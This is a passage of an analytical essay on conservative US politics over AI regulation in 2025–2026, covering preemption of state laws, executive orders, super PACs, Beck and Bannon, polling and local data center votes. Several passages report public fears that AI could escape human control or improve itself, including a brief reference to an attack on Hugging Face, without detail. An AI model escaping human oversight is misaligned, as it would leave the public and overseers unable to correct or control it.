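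The White House tried again in the autumn to preempt state AI laws, this time through the defense policy bill, which attracts unrelated proposals because Congress passes it every year. Congress left preemption out despite what Axios' *Trump signs executive order targeting state AI laws* described as intense pressure from Trump and the technology industry. Trump then turned to an executive order, a draft of which had leaked in November.

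### The order of December 11, 2025

An executive order directs federal officials and cannot cancel a state law, a point Bullock stresses because many headlines suggested otherwise. The order Trump signed on December 11 instructs federal officials to make state AI laws harder to pass and enforce.

The attorney general had 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force to sue states over their AI laws. The commerce secretary had to list "onerous" state laws, which would guide both the lawsuits and funding decisions. States with laws on the list could lose their share of the money in a $42.45 billion broadband program that wasn't needed for building networks. Bullock puts that money at more than $21 billion across all states. Other agencies, in consultation with Sacks, had to look for grants they could withhold. The order also asked the Federal Communications Commission and the Federal Trade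 Commission to explore whether federal rules could displace some state ones. Sacks and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, were to write a proposal for Congress.

The lawsuits have a doubtful legal basis. One theory, which Andreessen Horowitz put forward in September 2025, is that some state AI laws burden interstate commerce excessively. Courts read the Constitution as limiting such burdens even where Congress has passed no law. But in a 2023 case about pork, the Supreme Court held that a state law generally survives such a challenge unless it deliberately favors the state's own businesses, which these AI laws don't do. The firm's supporters prefer a 1970 case about cantaloupes, in which the court asked whether the burden on commerce was "clearly excessive" compared with the local benefits. Andreessen Horowitz says New York's RAISE Act, a safety law for advanced models, would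 do little to improve safety. Bullock replies that this is for New York's legislature to judge, and he expects courts to agree.

The threat to withhold broadband money is more serious, and it is awkward for Republicans. During the fight over the budget bill, Daniel Cochrane and Jack Fitzhenry of the conservative Heritage Foundation warned that small conservative states with large rural populations need the funds. California and New York can afford to lose them and keep their laws. A measure that Sacks justified partly as a defense against censorship by Democratic states could therefore discourage Republican states the most from regulating AI.

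Bannon told Axios that Sacks had "face-planted twice on jamming AI Amnesty into must-pass legislation" and was now misleading the president. By "amnesty" he meant freeing companies from state law without a federal law to replace it. Sacks had answered this charge on X earlier in the week, writing that preemption was a question of jurisdiction, not an amnesty or a moratorium, because companies develop a model in one state, train it in another and sell it in every state. He added that preemption would not force towns to accept data centers or displace general state laws that protect children.

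Bannon's charge fits the ten-year block well, since the block would have removed state rules without replacing them. It fits the December order less well, because the order called for a federal standard, though it directed lawyers to challenge state laws immediately and left the standard for later. The order only partly supported Sacks's assurance about children. It exempted child safety laws in its instructions for the proposal to Congress but, as Bullock pointed out, not in the sections on lawsuits and grants.

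Populists had sent the White House two alternative drafts that week, without success. Utah's Republican governor, Spencer Cox, had called for a version that would protect children as well as American competitiveness, according to Axios' *States defiant in face of Trump's AI executive order*. Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, went ahead with his own "AI Bill of Rights", which covered parental controls, privacy and data centers. He had earlier objected to Congress blocking the states without a "coherent regulatory scheme" of its own. Blackburn instead offered to help Trump write the federal law.

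### What Congress offered next

The White House published its proposal for Congress on March 20, 2026. The proposal's topics include protecting children, supporting creators and defending free speech, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on AI and national security. Within days, Sacks left his post as AI czar. He was a special government employee, a status limited to 130 days of work, according to Mitchell (2026) in *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar*. He became co-chair, with Kratsios, of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology.

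Andreessen is one of the council's first 13 members, along with Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Only one member is a university scientist, compared with eight of the 15 on Trump's first-term council (Taylor, 2026, *White House Announces PCAST Members*). The council can only advise, but the appointments gave both men a formal place near the president just as Congress took up the subject again. Trump gave their populist critics no comparable place.

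In June, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released a draft bill that would override state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In return, outside auditors would examine OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times (*Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026). Senate negotiators went further in September with a draft that would also override state laws, but would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

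In 15 months, supporters of preemption had gone from backing ten years without state or federal rules to backing a federal power to stop a release. That was a large concession to people who had demanded a real standard first. Neither draft had become law by the November elections. Senators were still negotiating over state laws, which suggests that Trump's order had not eliminated them.

### Trump's orders and the idea of government stakes

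Trump has not followed the tech right on everything. In May 2026 he planned to sign an order that would have asked companies to give the government early access to their most powerful models. He called off the signing hours before the ceremony, after the reported warnings from Sacks, Musk and Zuckerberg. He said the policy might dull America's technological edge, according to Newsday (2026). The tech right makes the same argument, but that doesn't prove their calls changed his mind.

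Trump signed a weaker version of the order on June 2. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) noted that it cut the review period from 90 days to 30. Participation remained voluntary, and the Washington Times (2026) reported that the order also bars interpreting the review as a licensing requirement. Bannon and his allies got a review, but not the mandatory testing and approval they had asked for in May.

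Three days later Trump said the government might take ownership stakes in AI companies. "You make them a partnership in this revolution," he told reporters. Senator Bernie Sanders had just proposed that the largest AI firms hand over half their stock to a public fund, and Sam Altman had privately suggested a government stake of some kind. That morning Sacks had attacked nationalization. Lichtenberg quotes his warning that America would not really win if it beat China but ended up with "a CCP-style social credit system" (CCP stands for Chinese Communist Party).

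Sacks sounds much like Beck here, but they disagree on the remedy. Sacks wants to keep the government away from AI companies, while Beck wants the government to stop them, at least when it comes to superintelligence.

By the autumn Trump had settled on cooperation with the companies. On September 29 he signed a voluntary accord with technology executives that covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Six AI firms joined (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Axios summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Vice President JD Vance praised working with the companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*).

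The same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in official documents, according to *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026). The new name covers everything from spam filters to the most advanced models. This makes Beck's demand for a prohibition on superintelligence harder to state in Washington, because in the government's terms it would now apply to all AI.

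### Leading the Future

The tech right also tried to win the argument through elections. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, started in August 2025 with about $100 million to push for light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. Super PACs may raise and spend unlimited sums on campaigns as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna are also among the network's biggest donors (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). A rival network, Public First, has backing from Anthropic and supports stronger safeguards. Both networks have one arm for Republican candidates and another for Democrats.

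Leading the Future's main target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act and ran in a Democratic congressional primary in June 2026. The group spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result did not give Leading the Future an ally.

After that the network grew cautious. A week before the November vote, Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculated that AI super PACs had put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races. Among such races, Leading the Future spent the most on South Carolina's Senate contest, where it supported the Republican Darline Graham. Stan puts the amount at $4.8 million, while White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, puts it at nearly $4.1 million. Graham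 lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline". The network also spent $509,000 in a North Carolina primary on Laurie Buckhout, who later lost the general election.

These defeats are poor evidence that voters rejected acceleration. Democrats won control of Congress that night, and most Republicans backed by either AI network in the closest races lost, including some backed by Public First. Their party probably mattered more than which network supported them. Votes on data centers are a better guide to opinion about AI because the measures had no party labels. The industry lost 40 of 41 of them.

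Leading the Future had just over $20 million left at the end of the campaign. It can spend again in 2028, but it now has to seek preemption from a Democratic Congress, and House Democrats rejected a three-year version in June even though it included audits.

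## Where Beck stands among conservatives who worry about AI

Conservatives who oppose fast AI development have different worries. Beck worries mostly about losing control of superintelligence and about who will hold power over AI. Others talk about jobs, children, religion, powerful companies, states' rights or local data centers. These worries call for different policies. A ban on superintelligence, for example, would not save office jobs that today's AI can do or protect children from today's chatbots.

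### The four coalitions

In January 2026, a month after Trump signed his order against state AI laws, the conservative news site the Daily Signal published *Inside ‘the Most Brutal Fight in Washington’* (Mitchell, 2026), which described four coalitions on the right competing for the president's attention. The tech accelerationists want AI built quickly, and some experts Mitchell consulted see Andreessen as the group's leader. The populists want to protect jobs and rebuild manufacturing. The pro-family coalition wants to protect children, and the national security coalition wants to keep American AI away from China. According to *Daily Signal Reporter Discusses White House’s AI Divide With Steve Bannon* (Perrotta, 2026), Mitchell told Bannon on his show that the other three coalitions were "united against the tech accelerationists".

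Bannon speaks for the populists in the article. He said AI was keeping people in their twenties out of administrative, managerial and junior technical jobs during the decade that matters most for entering a profession. Joe Allen, his former correspondent, thought AI could not yet replace many workers, but he wanted states to "throw sand in the gears" before it could. Allen sees states' rights mainly as a way to slow the companies down. Governors such as Ron DeSantis also object to losing their own power to make laws.

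The pro-family coalition talks about chatbots that encourage suicide and about fake pornography, but some of its members have a deeper religious objection. Daniel Cochrane of the Heritage Foundation told Mitchell that people who think human nature is material and programmable will have a different idea of a good life from people who believe in a soul. Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies wanted religious Americans to have a formal channel to the president's science adviser. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri made a similar case against transhumanism, the idea that people should use technology to go beyond human limits. He said in a speech that transhumanists reject the worth of the common man (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *ICYMI*, 2025). Hawley also belongs to the national security coalition, since he has proposed banning trade in AI technology with China.

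Mitchell does not mention Beck. Beck's religious beliefs bring him close to the pro-family coalition, and his fear of Chinese surveillance brings him close to the national security one. But he signed the superintelligence statement mainly because he feared that humans would lose control of AI. None of the four coalitions has this as its main concern, and few people in the dispute were stressing it at the time.

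Tim Estes, who founded a company that uses AI to make the internet safer for children, estimated that the three coalitions opposed to acceleration represent "80% plus" of Trump's base. He cited no poll, and he is involved in the fight himself. The coalitions also want different things. Estes thought all three could support Senator Marsha Blackburn's bill for a single federal AI rulebook, which would protect "children, creators, conservatives, and communities". But that rulebook could override the state laws that Allen wants to use against the companies.

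### Beck and Bannon compared

For years Bannon was one of the few people on the right who attacked unchecked AI, according to an ABC News report quoted in Raw Story's *'Dangerous': Steve Bannon leads MAGA civil war on Trump's AI policy*. Beck, who published a chapter on the subject in 2012, was another. They signed the same two documents, but they differ on almost everything else about AI.

Bannon's main fears are lost jobs and the power of the people who own AI. He can sound like Beck, as when he called AI "the most fundamental radical transformation in all human history" on his podcast in 2025. But he immediately complained that "the most irresponsible people" were in charge of it, according to Salon's *Summoning the demon* (2025). Bannon would have reason to object even if Beck turned out to be wrong about losing control of AI, because an AI that did exactly what its owners wanted could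 still take jobs and make those owners more powerful.

Bannon also wants tighter rules on the AI that companies are building now. Humans First, the conservative group that organized the May 2026 letter to Trump, compared AI to nuclear systems and aviation. The letter called for government approval, warning that the most powerful models could help people design bioweapons, break into infrastructure or manipulate financial markets. "This letter takes us next level," Bannon told Axios. Beck's proposals, a ban on superintelligence and an amendment against AI personhood, would not affect most current products.

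Both men distrust large technology companies, but Bannon is more willing to use the federal government against them. He calls Andreessen and his allies "oligarchs" who believe in "technofeudalism", according to Raw Story's *'Disgusting and revolting': Bannon scorches billionaire MAGA devotees in NYT interview*. The term means an economy in which the owners of technology rule the people who depend on it, as feudal lords ruled peasants. Beck fears centralized power in government as well as in companies. He sells an AI product of his own and wants towns to bargain with data center developers as a seller would. He has also warned about government surveillance, and an agency with the power to approve every advanced model would worry him. Their stated positions are closer, though, because the Pro-Human AI Declaration, which Beck signed, would require some testing before release.

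Bannon criticizes Trump's AI policy openly but usually blames the president's advisers. In December 2025 he warned that a fast, lightly regulated expansion of AI would unite the left and right against Trump, according to AlterNet's *Bannon warns Trump is walking into trap* (2025). A month later he said fear of losing jobs to AI was a major reason Trump was losing popularity with Generation Z. Mitchell noted that Trump's approval rating in that group had dropped 42 points in a year, but the drop alone doesn't show that AI caused it. Beck directs his warnings mostly at Sam Altman and other developers and has said much less about Trump, who is helping them build.

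Bannon is also far more willing than Beck to campaign with the left. By September 2026 he was backing a proposal by Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez to ban new data center construction. He said other political issues would not matter if the country got AI wrong, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Steve Bannon sides with progressive Democrats in battle over AI data centers*, which retold a Wall Street Journal report. Beck has put his name beside those of progressives, but his outlet was unenthusiastic about Sanders's bill against superintelligence. Republicans in Congress had not followed Bannon. The data center bill had no Senate co-sponsors, and its 14 House supporters were all Democrats.

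### Bannon and Sanders in Washington

On September 15, 2026, Bannon and Sanders spoke one after the other at the Pro-Human Assembly, a conference in Washington. A few days earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had promised in an essay to rein in development of the most advanced systems so that researchers could study the dangers. He cited the attack on Hugging Face and AI's growing ability to improve itself. Altman and Elon Musk quickly endorsed the essay. Trump rejected the idea of new federal rules and called fears of an existential threat "a hoax" the day before the conference, according to *AI Fears pair Bernie with Bannon* (Shepard and Birnbaum, 2026).

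Sanders said AI could escape human control, and Bannon praised him for doing "a great job of summarizing the risk". Both attacked the power of AI billionaires. Bannon accused AI companies of wanting to keep the profits while the public bore the risks, including the cost of any bailouts.

*Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (Javaid and Huo, 2026) describes the two men's proposals as "far apart". Sanders wanted Congress to pass a law. Bannon thought that would take too long and wanted Trump to issue an executive order, though Trump had just refused to act. Bannon had no easier route through the Republican leadership in Congress. House Speaker Mike Johnson was open to some rules but said, "We cannot have a moratorium on the development of AI."

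Sanders and Bannon disagreed even more about China. Sanders wanted Trump to negotiate a treaty with President Xi Jinping to pause advanced AI. Bannon wanted to "quarantine" the whole American AI industry from the Chinese Communist Party before turning to rules at home, according to *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* (Curi, 2026). The quarantine would keep all American chips out of China, whether legal or smuggled.

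Both plans address the objection that China would overtake the United States if American companies slowed down. A treaty would make China slow down too, but both governments would have to agree to it and find a way to check each other's compliance. A quarantine wouldn't need China's consent, but it would work only as long as Chinese developers needed American technology. It would also make a treaty harder to negotiate, unless Washington offered to lift it in exchange for a pause.

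The Future of Life Institute organized the conference and had also organized both documents, so the event is weak evidence that left and right are coming together on their own. Bannon's support for the data center ban is better evidence, since he took that position before he appeared on the institute's stage.

### Allen, Kremer and Hannity

Six days earlier in Dallas, Allen had debated the subject with a fellow conservative, the investor Joe Lonsdale. Lonsdale co-founded Palantir, whose software analyzes data for the military and other government agencies. The debate took place across town from the Republican midterm convention, shortly before Trump spoke there.

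Allen called AI systems "algorithmic immigrants" that companies were training in data centers to replace American workers. He said the attack on Hugging Face showed that "these immigrants are out of control". He also compared a data center to a mosque that people don't want in their neighborhood because those inside want a different future. The longest account of the debate, Gizmodo's *The Far-Right Pivots to Hating ‘Algorithmic Immigrants’*, called his examples racist. With the slogan, Allen linked fear about jobs to fear of losing control of AI, using language that Trump's supporters already knew from arguments about immigration.

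Allen had a better argument about responsibility. If a company's employees whispered to a child that he should kill himself, he said, they would face criminal charges. He saw some value in talking about AI as if it were human, because that could lead to accountability. Beck wants accountability too, but his amendment would get it by barring the law from ever treating an AI as a person.

Lonsdale replied that he was "obsessed with civil liberties" and that the rhetoric against AI and surveillance was part of a "psyop from the left", or psychological manipulation campaign. That poorly explains the views of Allen, who came from Bannon's show, and of Beck, who was warning about AI long before it became a campaign issue.

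Allen seems to have won the Dallas debate. Smith's (2026) report was headlined *AI loses a Dallas debate*, and Gizmodo thought the crowd was fairly evenly divided at first and favored Allen by the end. But Gizmodo had no reporter in the room and judged by applause. Smith described the audience as "hard-right", so it may not have been typical of Republican voters.

Amy Kremer, who chairs Humans First, puts more stress on corporate power. She is a former leader of the Tea Party, the conservative protest movement that began in 2009, and helped organize the rally that preceded the January 6 riot at the Capitol. She said of the technology billionaires around Trump, "All they care about is power and control and money," according to Raw Story's *Trump's tech allies are losing a fight they didn't see coming* (2026). In June 2026 her group was planning rallies against data centers in five states,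 in "the spirit of the Tea Party". Humans First shares the Tea Party's anger at elites, but it wants the federal government to approve AI models, whereas the original Tea Party, which Beck promoted on Fox News, wanted a smaller federal government.

Sean Hannity, who hosts shows on radio and Fox News, has given airtime to the fear that Beck stresses. In The Sean Hannity Show's *The AI Point of No Return* (2026), he asked Nate Soares whether AI could become powerful enough to escape human control. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, formerly the Singularity Institute, which Beck drew on in 2012. In the show's *Best of Hannity* (2026), Hannity debated Daniel Kokotajlo, another signer of the superintelligence statement, who warned about AI that improves itself and about the concentration of power. Both September 2026 interviews reached a large conservative audience,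 but they don't show that Hannity accepts the argument.

### What the polls show about Republicans

The Future of Life Institute released a poll with the superintelligence statement. The firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 American adults online between September 29 and October 5, 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points for the whole sample. The institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 64% thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5% wanted companies to develop it "as quickly as possible".

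The 64% in Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) combines the 30% of adults who opposed superhuman AI permanently with about 34% who would accept it once it was safe. The firm classed another 16% as ambiguous, and a further 16% accepted development under current conditions, including the 5% who wanted it as fast as possible. Tegmark used the 5% to claim that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", as Hardin reported. But his 95% includes about 11% who would let companies build it through normal business, as well as everyone whose position was ambiguous or unsure.

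Before answering, respondents read a description of superhuman AI, defined much as the statement defines superintelligence. They read that many researchers think it could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks, that supporters promise "enormous benefits", and that critics warn of "extreme risks". The description is reasonably balanced, but it means the poll measured what people think after a short briefing. 67% said solving major scientific challenges was a good reason to build superhuman AI, and 66% said the possible extinction of humanity was a good reason not to, so at least 33% accepted both reasons.

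Bryson Gillette did not publish how Republicans in the poll divided on superhuman AI. It described the 64% as ideologically similar to adults overall, which suggests that conservatives were not rare among them. But Republicans made up 47% of those who accepted development under current conditions. If they were about two fifths of the whole sample, roughly 19% of Republicans accepted it, compared with 16% of all adults. By that estimate, Republicans were slightly more favorable to superhuman AI than other adults, but most still did not support building it under current conditions.

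Republicans also favored regulation. Of the approaches to advanced AI that the firm asked about, slow and heavily regulated development had the most support among both Republicans and Democrats. Republicans' second choice was to regulate AI like software, while Democrats' was to regulate it like pharmaceuticals, with extensive testing before release. A Republican could therefore support regulating AI and still oppose the approval system Bannon wants.

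Conservatives were also more likely to trust nobody for guidance on AI safety. One in five adults overall said they trusted nobody, compared with 29% of conservatives and 31% of Republican women. This matters because the statement would lift the prohibition only after a broad scientific consensus, and some of Beck's listeners might not believe scientists who announced one.

The institute had a stake in the result and called for more surveys by independent researchers. The nonpartisan Pew Research Center found in 2025 that about half of Republicans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, almost the same share as among Democrats. This suggests broad unease on the right, but people can worry about chatbots or deepfakes without having an opinion on superintelligence. To test fairly whether Beck and Bannon speak for conservative voters, a pollster would need to show Republicans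 the statement's exact wording, without briefing them first, and report their answers separately.

### Data centers

Data centers have divided conservatives more visibly than superintelligence has. At the end of August 2026, Trump wrote that communities should reject them only if they wanted to end up "backwards and poor". *Fox News tries to cool conservative anger over AI* (Tesfaye, 2026) reports that the Fox News hosts Greg Gutfeld, Jesse Watters, Laura Ingraham and Will Cain pushed back against opponents of data centers in September. Bannon wants to stop all new construction. Beck is between these positions. He thinks towns may refuse a data center but should first see what they can get for it.

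Voters have mostly sided with data center opponents. CNBC counted 41 local measures in ten states in November 2026, and the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. A Gallup poll cited by Gizmodo found that Americans would rather have a nuclear power plant in their community than an AI data center.

These results show how unpopular data centers are, but they are weak evidence that people fear superintelligence. Opponents in the November votes talked about utility bills, water use and air pollution, as Capital B reported in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026), and the same complaints could apply to a factory. A developer could answer them by paying for its own power and using less water, but that would not reassure someone who expects AI to escape human control. The measures also came from places where somebody cared enough to put the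 question on a ballot, and the results aren't broken down by party.

A vote against a data center doesn't stop the computing, because the company can build somewhere else. Someone who wants American AI to advance quickly may still vote against a noisy data center nearby. Beck, by contrast, fears superintelligence but does not oppose data centers outright.

In Dallas, Allen made the best case for a connection when he called data centers "a constant humming reminder of a future they don't believe in". Some voters may well see them that way, since a data center is one of the few parts of the AI industry that a town can reject. But The Jerusalem Post listed power and water use, job losses, distrust of big technology companies and surveillance as the concerns that Sanders shares with the populist right, and did not include superintelligence. Governor Greg Abbott of Texas, a Republican, had praised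 the economic benefits of data centers before he moved to pause or restrict some projects. Complaints about electricity and water would be enough to explain his change.
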